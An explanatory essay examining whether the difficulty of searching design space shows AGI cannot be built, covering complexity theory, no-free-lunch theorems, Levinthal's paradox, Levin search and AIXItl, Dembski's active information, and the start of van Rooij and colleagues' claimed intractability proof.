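# Does the difficulty of searching for intelligence show that it cannot be built?

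## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. People have long disputed whether anyone can build one. Some pessimists usually grant that thinking may be a form of computation and that a suitable program may exist, but deny that anybody could find it. They argue that designs that yield intelligence are so rare among all possible designs that no feasible search would reach one. A related argument is based on the failure of AI researchers, over decades, to design an intelligent machine. The best-known objection to both arguments is that the same reasoning would rule out human brains, which exist.

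### The search argument

Few authors state the argument in full. Its common form has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designs that yield intelligence make up a tiny part of the space of possible designs.
2. Builders have no method much better than searching that space.
3. The search costs more than anyone can pay.
4. Therefore nobody will build an intelligent machine.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post by Squark, gives a clear version of the argument. If a formula scored every program for intelligence, designing an AGI would be an optimisation problem: finding a program with a high enough score. Squark conjectures that the computation needed to solve this problem grows exponentially with the length of the program. Squark claims only a "significant probability" that building an AGI from scratch is infeasible, and calls the reasoning handwaving in the discussion under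 the post.

Van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive scientists (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, similarly treat building human-like AI as a search through a space of possibilities, and they claim to prove that no method of learning from data can complete that search in a realistic time. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, state the first two premises as a hypothesis to test, which they call Hard Intelligence. Under this hypothesis, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, and no smooth path of small improvements leads to human-level performance. The lack of a path matters as much as the rarity, because with such a path a builder could start with a poor algorithm and improve it gradually, and the size of the space would hardly matter.

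Eric Holloway, quoted in Mind Matters News (2020), accepts that randomised techniques can help tune a program's parameters but thinks the search space is too large to rely on them. In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, Dembski argues that a chess program successfully searches a well-defined space, but a general intelligence would also have to find the right method for each new situation. He calls this a search for a search and believes it is intractable.

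Premise 1 alone establishes very little. Almost no string of characters is a readable letter of complaint, yet people write such letters every day because they do not pick strings at random. The argument depends almost entirely on premises 2 and 3, and on what "search" means in them.

### The argument from failed design

An engineer may object that nobody builds bridges by searching the space of bridges. Engineers understand the parts and put them together. Pessimists answer with the record of AI research: clever people have tried to design intelligence in this way and have not managed it, so it is probably beyond them. Dembski argues partly along these lines, from the claim that the field has made no headway on a master algorithm that would choose among its specialised ones. (Dembski was writing when a sceptic could still call machine translation a dud.)

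*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts the manual design of general AI with what it calls AI-generating algorithms, simple processes that would produce intelligence as Darwinian evolution did on Earth. Clune thinks that such algorithms may be the fastest path. A pessimist can use the same division to argue that intelligence cannot be built. If people cannot design it, they must search for it, and if the search takes too much computation, that approach fails too. Someone who rejects this argument would have to explain either why designs have failed if search is unnecessary, or where the computation for a search would come from.

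This dilemma holds only if design and search are separate routes, and in practice builders mix them. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes a common mixture in which a person designs the learning algorithm, and an automatic procedure then tries many settings for it and keeps what works best. Design narrows the space that has to be searched, so the mixture may succeed even where pure design and pure search would both fail.

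### Search spaces, blind and guided

A search space is the set of all candidate solutions to a problem. The candidates may be programs, the weights of a neural network, or genomes. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has a search space of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations.

Blind search means trying candidates without any information about where good ones lie. A thief facing a four-dial lock in good condition has to search this way, and needs about 5,000 tries on average. Guided search uses earlier results or prior knowledge to choose the next candidate. If the lock is worn and each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can settle the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. The search space is the same size, but the thief now learns from each failed try whether a digit is correct.

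A commenter under Squark's post says that for blind search to be the only method available, every candidate must be equally likely to be the answer, and a bad candidate must carry no information about where a good one lies. The commenter adds that real-world problems very rarely meet these conditions. Natural selection and gradient descent are both guided. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the network's errors, makes those changes and repeats. Shulman and Bostrom, like many writers, call evolution "blind", meaning that it has no foresight. Earlier results still direct later trials, because each generation descends from the survivors of the last.

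The argument can shift between two senses of "search". If the word means blind search, premise 3 is very plausible, but premise 2 then means that builders have little better than random trial, which is false of anyone who trains a network by gradient descent. If the word also covers guided search, premise 2 is hard to deny, but premise 3 then needs some reason to think that every guided search would take too many resources, and the size of the space is not such a reason.

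### Polynomial and exponential cost

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that even when we know a computer can solve a problem, how fast it can do so is more than a practical matter. Complexity theory studies the resources that computations need, and it classifies problems by how those resources grow with the size of the problem, written *n*.

A host who introduces *n* guests to one another makes roughly *n*²/2 introductions. This is polynomial growth, in which the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*. A host who considers every possible guest list drawn from *n* acquaintances has 2ⁿ lists to consider, because each person is either on the list or off it. Each extra acquaintance doubles the number of lists, which is exponential growth.

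| Steps | *n* = 10 | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² (polynomial) | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| *n*³ (polynomial) | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2^√*n* (in between) | 9 | 134 | 1,024 |
| 2ⁿ (exponential) | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A computer running a billion steps a second would finish 2ⁿ steps in a microsecond for *n* = 10, 13 days for *n* = 50, and 40 trillion years for *n* = 100.

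A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle, but only with resources that grow faster than any polynomial. A builder with a particular size in mind may learn little from this, as the in-between row of the table shows. The quantity 2^√*n* eventually outgrows every polynomial, and it overtakes *n*² at *n* = 256, yet at *n* = 100 it is only about a tenth of *n*². A commenter suggested to Squark that the resources needed to design an AGI might grow exponentially and a human-level machine might still be within reach, and Squark agreed.

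### NP-hardness and the worst case

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of an organiser who must house 400 philosophers at a conference. Suppose there is room for only 100 and certain pairs refuse to stay in the same building. The organiser can quickly check a proposed list of 100 guests by looking at its 4,950 pairs. But there are about 10⁹⁶ possible lists, and nobody knows a method that finds an acceptable one quickly in every case.

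NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of those it can also solve in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. Most researchers suspect that no fast general method exists for solving such problems, but Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how decades of effort failed to settle the question. The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, do not settle it either, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out.

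P ≠ NP would not imply that NP-hard problems require near-exhaustive search. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) summarises as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential but more than polynomial time, so it belongs in the table's in-between row. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed a slightly weaker time bound than the one in OpenAI's paper, but one that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

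NP-hardness is also a form of worst-case hardness. It implies that at least some instances of a problem are hard, but does not determine how hard the others are. For example, packing boxes into a limited space is NP-hard in general, but most families can fit their luggage into the car. SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, is also NP-hard. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) remark in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that programs often solve it very efficiently in practice, although they still take exponential time on some practical instances. SAT is easy if every clause of the formula has only two terms. Guerzhoy (2024) uses this special case, 2-SAT, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* to point out that the hardness of SAT does not imply that a particular instance is hard.

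### Inductive bias

Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6 answer 8. The formula 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) fits the three numbers just as well and gives 14 as the next. People who answer 8 show an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs such a bias, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data.

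Machines have such biases too. Guerzhoy cites convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Researchers believe this makes them easy to train on photographs. A learner with a bias that suits the problem may succeed where blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find a suitable bias for AGI, but adds that nobody has proved that they cannot.

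### Four different conclusions

"Nobody will build an intelligent machine" can mean at least four things. The strongest is that such a machine is impossible in principle, as a perpetual-motion machine is. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) defend this claim in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, starting from thermodynamics and mathematics. A weaker claim is that AGI could exist but that finding it would take more resources than anyone could realistically have. Van Rooij and colleagues defend this, and borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, also argues from resources, starting from the physical reality of computation. A still weaker claim is that AGI will be very expensive, as the moon landings were, but that a rich state or company could pay for it if it chose to. The fourth claim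 is only that AGI will arrive late.

The search argument cannot show that intelligence is impossible to build in principle, because it is about how hard intelligence is to find, which assumes there is something to find. At most, it can show that building intelligence is infeasible, and only if premise 3 holds for every method that builders could use. Decades of failed attempts are decent evidence that AGI will take a long time, but much weaker evidence that no amount of resources would be enough to build it.

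Authors move between these claims, sometimes within a page. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the task as intrinsically intractable, then draw conclusions about systems built in the next few decades and about whether AGI is inevitable. Denying that AGI is inevitable is weaker than making any of the four claims, and Guerzhoy, who rejects their proof, agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Dembski says he is not claiming strict impossibility. Squark's conclusion covers only machines designed from scratch, and leaves open the possibility of building one by reverse engineering the brain.

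*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models more finely. Some sceptics hold that human-level language is uncomputable, or that it is not a computational process at all, either of which would make it impossible in principle for a computer. Others make claims about resources, either that human-level language is intractable or that a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy also separates "cannot", which requires a proof, from "may not be able to", which is a conjecture.

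### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if its reasoning would also prove something known to be false. Suppose a critic in 1900 had argued that no machine heavier than air could fly, because whatever is heavier than air falls. The same reasoning would show that birds cannot fly. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out that birds, bats and insects had demonstrated flight long before people managed it.

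The objection shows that a step in the argument is faulty but not which one, and a careful critic can often fall back on a narrower claim. The critic of 1900 could have said that no available engine gave enough power for its weight. Only a study of engines could refute that claim, since the existence of birds is consistent with it.

In a similar exchange under Squark's post, a commenter observed that many of its arguments would apply equally to object recognition and chess, where working systems already existed. Squark replied that such systems are narrow, whereas an AGI would be a "magic wand" to which people could delegate any problem. Squark was right to point to a difference, but the reply succeeds only if that difference is what makes the search difficult. Squark offered suggestive analogies for this but no proof.

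The next sections start with the size of the space and the difficulty of searching it (premises 1 and 3). They then consider whether any method could make the search easier (premises 2 and 3), drawing on the claimed proof of 2024 and the record of hard problems that people solve anyway. Evolution is a test of the whole chain of premises because natural selection did produce the human brain, and the weight of that case depends on how lucky natural selection was and how much computation it took. The history of AI research is a test of the argument from failed design. The discussion then turns to the step to the conclusion and what a sound argument would have to establish to justify it.

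## The size of a search space and the cost of searching it

The search argument goes from the rarity of intelligent designs (premise 1) to a search that would take more resources than anyone has (premise 3). For blind search, a formula connects the two. If the search never tries a candidate twice, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of trials as (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *N* is the number of candidates and *n* is the number of acceptable ones. If 100 combinations opened the four-dial lock instead of one, the average would fall from about 5,000 tries to 99.

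Even for a blind search, the time required therefore depends on the proportion of acceptable candidates, and a large space can be easy to search. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, gives the example that 916 random trials have a 99.99% chance of finding a candidate from the best 1%, whatever the size of the space. Pessimists about AGI can accept this, because under premise 1 the proportion is minute, and a program in the best 1% of all programs would almost certainly be useless. But they still need a reason to think that a builder's search would take about as long as a blind one. Two well-known calculations, one about typing and one about proteins, show how much faster a guided search can be.

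### Dawkins's monkey

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins asks how long a monkey at a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar would take to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Each character can take 27 values, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10³⁰ years to find the line by guessing whole strings.

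He then wrote a program that starts with a random string and copies it many times, with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target and repeats the process with that copy. In one run, the best copy after 10 generations was still gibberish. After 30 generations it was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and after 43 it was the target.

The search time is easier to calculate for a slightly different procedure. The monkey types 28 characters, then in each round keeps the correct ones and retypes the rest. Each retyped character has a 1 in 27 chance of being correct. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, find that the phrase takes about 105 rounds. Doubling the phrase's length raises the number of possible strings to about 10⁸⁰, but the number of rounds only to about 123, because the monkey works on all the characters at once.

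Critics object that Dawkins's program contains the answer from the start, since it compares every copy with the target. Dawkins himself called the example misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant goal and selects only for survival and reproduction. So the example shows that a search can succeed in a vast space if it has a helpful score, but it gives no evidence that such a score exists for genomes or AI designs.

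A searcher can, however, score a candidate without knowing the answer. In a later book, *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins described programs that evolve spider webs by counting the flies each web catches. These programs do need partial credit, meaning that a slightly better web must catch slightly more flies. If the score in the *Hamlet* program had shown only whether the whole phrase was right, the program would have done no better than the monkey.

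### Levinthal's paradox

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find this shape by trying all the possible ones. In the version that Zwanzig and colleagues give, a chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds, and each bond can take three positions. That makes 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A protein that tried 10¹³ shapes a second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all. But *Life in Phases*, a review of how proteins behave in solution, gives measured folding times from microseconds to hours.

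Zwanzig and colleagues resolve the paradox with a simple model. Each bond has one correct position and two incorrect ones, and it flips between them at random. Incorrect bonds become correct at a rate *k*₁, and correct bonds become incorrect at a rate *k*₀. If all three positions have the same energy, bonds go wrong twice as fast as they come right, because there are two ways to be wrong. Now suppose that an incorrect position costs some extra energy *U*. The ratio of the two rates becomes

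*K* = *k*₀/*k*₁ = 2e^(−*U*/*kT*),

where *kT* is a measure of the energy of random thermal motion. For a chain of *N* bonds, the average time until every bond is correct is roughly

(1 + *K*)^*N* / (*N* *k*₀).

Zwanzig and colleagues set *k*₁ at a billion per second. For 100 bonds, the formula then gives these times:

| Energy penalty *U* | *K* | (1 + *K*)¹⁰⁰ | Average folding time |
|---|---|---|---|
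| 0 | 2 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 *kT* | 0.74 | 9 × 10²³ | 400,000 years |
| 2 *kT* | 0.27 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 second |
| 3 *kT* | 0.10 | 13,000 | about a microsecond |

(The time in the top row is longer than Levinthal's because the model tries fewer shapes a second.)

An energy penalty of 2 *kT* is small and physically reasonable, yet it cuts the search time from far more than the age of the universe to a second. The time still grows exponentially with the length of the chain, because the penalty only lowers the number raised to the power *N*, from 3 to 1.27. A chain of 200 bonds would take nearly 400 years with the same penalty, but about a hundredth of a second with a penalty of 3 *kT*. A modest amount of guidance can therefore make an exponential search practical at the sizes that matter, even if it would fail at much larger ones.

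In a protein, forces between the amino acids create the bias towards the right answer, although one could object that this model, like Dawkins's program, simply assumes it. According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, Levinthal himself explained fast folding by local interactions that form early and guide the rest of the folding. Zwanzig and colleagues present their model as highly simplified, and it does not predict how any particular protein folds. Even so, Rose judges in *Protein folding* that a suitably biased search resolves the paradox satisfactorily.

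Levinthal's arithmetic was correct, and he rightly concluded from it that proteins do not search at random. Anyone who had concluded that proteins cannot fold would have wrongly assumed that search must fail in a vast space. That assumption would have been correct if every incorrect shape had the same energy. Biophysicists compare that case to a golf course that is flat everywhere except at the hole, so nothing guides a randomly rolling ball toward it. A pessimist about AGI has to argue that the space of designs is like that golf course.

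### Trying every program

Suppose builders had no guidance and had to try every program. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described an efficient way to do this for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. His method runs all programs side by side and gives each program of *l* bits about 2^−*l* of the computing time. If some program of *l* bits would solve the problem in *t* steps, Levin's method solves it in about 2^*l* × *t* steps, even if nobody knows in advance which program that is.

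The factor 2^*l* soon becomes enormous. Take a program that solves a problem in one second:

- If the program is 20 bits long, Levin's method needs about 12 days.
- If it is 50 bits long, roughly six characters of text, the method needs about 36 million years.
- If it is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, the method needs about 10³⁰¹ seconds.

With a computer a billion times faster, the method could handle a program 30 bits longer in the same time, which is less than four characters.

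Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extends the idea from single problems to whole agents. He first defines an ideal agent, AIXI, which considers every computable environment it might be in and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter therefore constructs a limited version, which people now call AIXI*tl*. It works as follows:

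1. Go through all strings of a certain length and pick out those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates the reward it will earn.
2. Keep the programs to which these proofs apply, and discard any longer than *l* bits.
3. Run every remaining program for *t* steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, observe what happens, and return to step 3.

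Each cycle takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps. Going through the proofs at the start takes even longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter proves that, by a measure based on these reward estimates, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. If a program of moderate length could match human intelligence and justify its estimates, so could AIXI*tl*, given an absurd amount of time. Hutter presents this as reducing AI to a question of computation, but admits that it may only move the problem to a different level.

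AIXI*tl* is useful to pessimists because it gives a definite figure for the computation exhaustive search requires, and that figure is hopelessly large. But because the figure is for only one method, it is an upper bound on the computation needed to find an intelligent program, and premise 3 requires a lower bound that applies to every method.

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark proposes a quantity that would give a rough lower limit. The Levin-Kolmogorov complexity of a program is the smallest value of *l* + log₂ *t* over all methods that could produce it, where *l* is the length of the method in bits and *t* is its running time. If this value is large for every AGI, then no short method can produce one quickly, however cleverly it searches. Squark suspects that the value is large but does not prove it.

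Hutter raised a similar worry in 2000, which he thought more serious than the objection that the brain might use physics that no computer can imitate. He wrote that evolution had enormous computational power and may have stored the results in our genes. He compared these results to Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. The first *n* binary digits of Ω contain the answers to 2^*n* problems that no general procedure can solve, so a few digits would be very useful, but computing them takes an extremely long time. If human intelligence depends on something similar, even a short, cleverly designed algorithm might take too long to arrive at it. Builders could copy the information from genes or brains, but Hutter thought a simple formal definition of AI would then be impossible.

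The size of the genome limits this inheritance. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits or about 750 megabytes. An exhaustive search for even a millionth of that would be infeasible. However, Hutter's worry concerns short algorithms that start with nothing, and a learner with plenty of data is in a different position. The data count towards *l* in the Levin-Kolmogorov formula, so a high Levin-Kolmogorov complexity for AGI would not rule out a short learning algorithm with a lot of data. Developers train today's language models on far more than 750 megabytes of text, most of it written by people whose brains already had whatever evolution supplied. Whether text passes on the part that matters is an empirical question. How much computation evolution used to gather the inherited information is a separate question.

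### The no-free-lunch theorem

Levin and Hutter leave open the possibility that a cleverer method would do much better than exhaustive search. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, which seems to rule out such a method.

The theorem concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f*, known as an objective function, that gives each candidate a score. A search method picks a candidate, learns its score, and uses all the scores so far to pick the next candidate, never repeating one. Take any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of trials *m*, any performance measure *c* and any value *k*. Then

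Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*s*(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*s*(*f*, *m*, *b*))),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. Here *s*(*f*, *m*, *a*) is the list of scores that method *a* obtains in *m* trials on *f*, and δ equals 1 if its two arguments are the same and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which a method achieves performance *k*, and the two counts are equal.

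A case with three candidates, numbered 1 to 3, is small enough to check by hand. Each candidate has a score of 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. Method A tries candidate 1 and then candidate 2, whatever candidate 1 scores. Method B tries candidate 2 first, then candidate 1 if the score was 1 or candidate 3 if it was 0.

| Scores of candidates 1, 2, 3 | Scores that A finds | Scores that B finds |
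|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each method finds each of the four possible pairs of scores exactly twice. Any performance measure that depends only on the scores is therefore the same for both, so B gains nothing on average by responding to what it finds. For example, if the aim is to find a 1 within two trials, each method succeeds on six of the eight functions. A fails on 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, while B fails on 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0.

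The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It compares numbers of trials and leaves out computing time. It also assumes that a method learns nothing about a candidate except its score. Wolpert and Macready exclude techniques that judge partial solutions, and gradient descent also violates this assumption because it uses the slope as well as the score. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) adds that, apart from a few extreme cases, there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers. This limits the theorem less than it seems to, because a digital computer can represent only finitely many numbers.

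### Averaging over all possible problems

The theorem is correct, so a pessimist who wants to use it against AGI has to show that its average is relevant to the problems that builders face. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, explains that giving every function the same weight, as the average does, is mathematically equivalent to drawing each candidate's score independently at random, so the scores a searcher has already seen carry no information about the rest. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled pack that lies face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

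Real problems usually have some pattern. Suppose that only three of the eight functions in the table ever occurred: 1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0; and 1, 1, 1. In these functions the scores never rise from left to right. Method A now finds a 1 on its first try every time, while B still fails on 1, 0, 0. A has an advantage because starting on the left suits these problems.

According to Igel and Toussaint, if all the functions in a set are equally likely, every search method performs the same on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that whenever the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's scores among the candidates. The set of three functions above fails the condition because it contains 1, 0, 0 but not 0, 1, 0. Few sets meet the condition. With three candidates and two scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed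 under permutation, and with ten candidates the proportion is about one in 10³⁰⁵.

That count would matter little if the rare exceptions were the sets people care about. Igel and Toussaint therefore also look at properties that real problems tend to have. A set is not closed under permutation if some candidates are neighbours and others are not, and neighbours' scores never differ by the largest possible amount. Most practical problems plausibly have this property. For example, making one bolt in a bridge a millimetre thicker does not turn an excellent design into a worthless one.

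Häggström makes the same point about genomes. If fitness were assigned to genomes at random, changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Everyone carries new mutations, so no one would survive. Similar genomes usually have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering. Clustering also makes it sensible for a search to stay near a good candidate, because similar candidates are more likely than unrelated ones to be even better.

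Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the assumption that all functions are equally likely as a tool for proving results about other cases, not as a recommendation. The result he cares about most is that a method performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on. He also warns that although real problems are not uniformly distributed, this does not justify any particular method, because a method can be aligned with the wrong structure. For example, a searcher who always starts on the right would do badly on the three functions above.

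### Active information

William Dembski, a leading advocate of the view that living things show the work of an intelligent designer, used the theorem to attack evolution in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). As Häggström reconstructs the argument, either fitness is distributed among genomes at random, in which case natural selection is no better than blind search, or it has a structure that helps the search, in which case a designer must have put that structure there.

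Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later turned this idea into a measurement. Let *p* be the probability that a blind search finds the target, and *q* the probability that some other search does. The active information of the other search is

*I*₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*).

For a single guess at Dawkins's phrase, *p* is 1 in 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. A program that is sure to find the phrase has *q* = 1, and so about 133 bits of active information. Dembski and Marks claim that a search beats blind search only if somebody or something has put this information in. They add that searching for a good search, which Dembski thinks a general intelligence would have to do, is on average at least as hard as the original search. In *Bernoulli's Principle of Insufficient Reason and Conservation of Information in Computer Search* (2009), they base this conservation of information on the old rule of probability that someone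 with no prior knowledge should treat all possibilities as equally likely.

The formula is harmless as a measure of how much better a search does than a blind guess. Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, points out that the kinds of information Dembski had introduced earlier are all closely tied to logarithms of special probabilities, and so is active information. A search with 133 bits of active information succeeds 2¹³³ times as often as a blind guess. This number does not identify the source of the advantage, and in particular it does not show that somebody who knew the answer supplied it.

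In the game of twenty questions, a player can identify any one of a million objects, because 20 yes-or-no answers distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. Similarly, the answers to 134 well-chosen questions would identify Dawkins's phrase among all 10⁴⁰ strings. The amount of information needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the space. The player gets this information from the answers during the game, just as a spider-web program gets it from the flies and a neural network gets it from its training data.

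Critics have mostly attacked the idea that structure needs a special explanation. Häggström says that uniform distributions have no privileged status as descriptions of nature, and that clustering follows from the ordinary fact that similar causes tend to have similar effects. In *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* he gives the example of an image, which would almost certainly look plain grey if every arrangement of pixels were equally likely, yet nobody expects that of a photograph. *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) quotes a critic who argues that scientists judge a model by how accurately it describes and predicts, not by how far it departs from uniformity. According to *Does CSI enable us to detect Design?* (2013), the search-for-a-search argument is about where the pattern of fitness came from, and does not dispute the claim that natural selection works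 once the pattern is there.

The critics disagree about coevolution, in which species evolve in response to one another. According to Häggström, the objection that the theorem does not apply to coevolution comes from a 2002 review by Wolpert. Wolpert later wrote that there are some free lunches in coevolution. Häggström thinks that one could easily devise a no-free-lunch theorem for it, but that the theorem would be just as irrelevant to biology, again because real fitness is clustered.

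Wolpert's own mathematics gives some support to the idea of a search for a search. When he averages over every possible distribution of problems, including the highly structured ones, the methods still perform equally well on average. So a defender of Dembski could say that builders who want to exploit structure must first find out which structure the world has, and that the theorem applies to this task too.

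But this reasoning would also rule out all learning from experience. Scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each one on held-back data and keeping the most accurate. Wolpert imagines a rival scientist who always keeps the least accurate. The rival does just as well when results are averaged over all possible worlds, yet nobody would adopt this policy, and Wolpert does not suggest that anyone should. He concludes that science depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. Anyone who uses the theorem to show that machines cannot search successfully has to drop that assumption, and without it people could not learn anything either.

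The claim that information must come from an intelligent source is also an odd argument against AI, because AI has intelligent builders. Even if Dembski and Marks were right about evolution, engineers could put information into their machines through the design, the training data and the choice of rewards. A pessimist would have to show that AGI needs more information than people and data can provide, and the formula for active information does not show that.

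Marks argues against AI more directly in *Non-Computable You* (2022). He holds that computers can only carry out algorithms, that human creativity and understanding are not algorithmic, and that apparent creativity in a program comes from its programmers. The last claim resembles the idea that every successful search succeeds because of outside information. But his case as a whole depends on the claim that some human abilities are not computable. If that were true, the difficulty of the search would not matter, because no program would have those abilities.

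### Testing for structure

A search in a vast space can succeed if the space has structure and the search method exploits it. Whether a given space has such structure is an empirical question. Häggström describes an experiment that would help to answer it. An experimenter would choose 1,000 pairs of neighbouring candidates, with each pair far from all the others, and measure the scores of all 2,000. If scores within a pair were nearly always close and scores from different pairs usually were not, that would be strong evidence that neighbouring candidates tend to have similar scores throughout the space. Someone who insisted that every possible assignment of scores to candidates was equally likely could not accept this evidence, because on that assumption nothing about the other scores can be inferred from the 2,000 measured ones.

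AI developers run a version of this experiment whenever they train a neural network. Gradient descent works only if small changes to the weights tend to bring small improvements, so it would fail on a landscape that, like a golf course, is flat except for a few small holes. Its success on many tasks shows that these tasks have structure it can exploit, with some help from the networks' inductive biases.

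This is weaker evidence about AGI than it may seem. Häggström notes that clustering does not guarantee that a local search will reach the highest peaks. A climber who only walks uphill may end up on a small hill, separated from the mountain by a deep valley. Likewise, the space of AI designs could slope gently upwards around every design people have tried and still contain no gradual path to human-level performance, as Shulman and Bostrom's hypothesis of Hard Intelligence supposes.

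## The claimed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved the kind of lower bound that premise 3 requires, at least for machine learning. Their main concern is cognitive science. They think psychologists who treat AI systems as models of the mind get a distorted picture of people, and they want to show that engineers cannot produce a faithful model by training on human data. If their proof worked, it would also rule out the most popular route to AGI.

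### Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions

The proof begins with a thought experiment about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Ingenia has advantages that no real engineer has. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, and Ingenia can keep drawing new ones. Ingenia can also freely use any machine learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation. This guarantees that a suitable program exists, because the program that human minds run would be one.

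Real engineers mostly train on text from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what situation. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore reason that if the problem is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for everyone else. This is a normal way to prove a lower bound, but it is valid only if the idealised task is no harder than the real one in any respect.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

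Van Rooij and colleagues turn Ingenia's task into a mathematical problem, which they call AI-by-Learning. They write every situation and every behaviour as a string of binary digits and use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | a situation, written in *n* bits |
| *b* | a behaviour, written in *m* bits |
| *B* | the set of all possible behaviours |
| *B*ₛ | the behaviours that a person might show in situation *s* |
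| *D* | the distribution that supplies the examples, which are pairs (*s*, *b*) |
| *A* | the algorithm that Ingenia is looking for, which responds to *s* with the behaviour *A*(*s*) |
| *K* | the greatest length that the program for *A* may have |
| δ(*n*) | the least acceptable probability that Ingenia's method finds a good enough *A* |
| ε(*n*) | the margin by which *A* must beat chance |

Given *K* and a way of sampling from *D*, Ingenia must find a program of length at most *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

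Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

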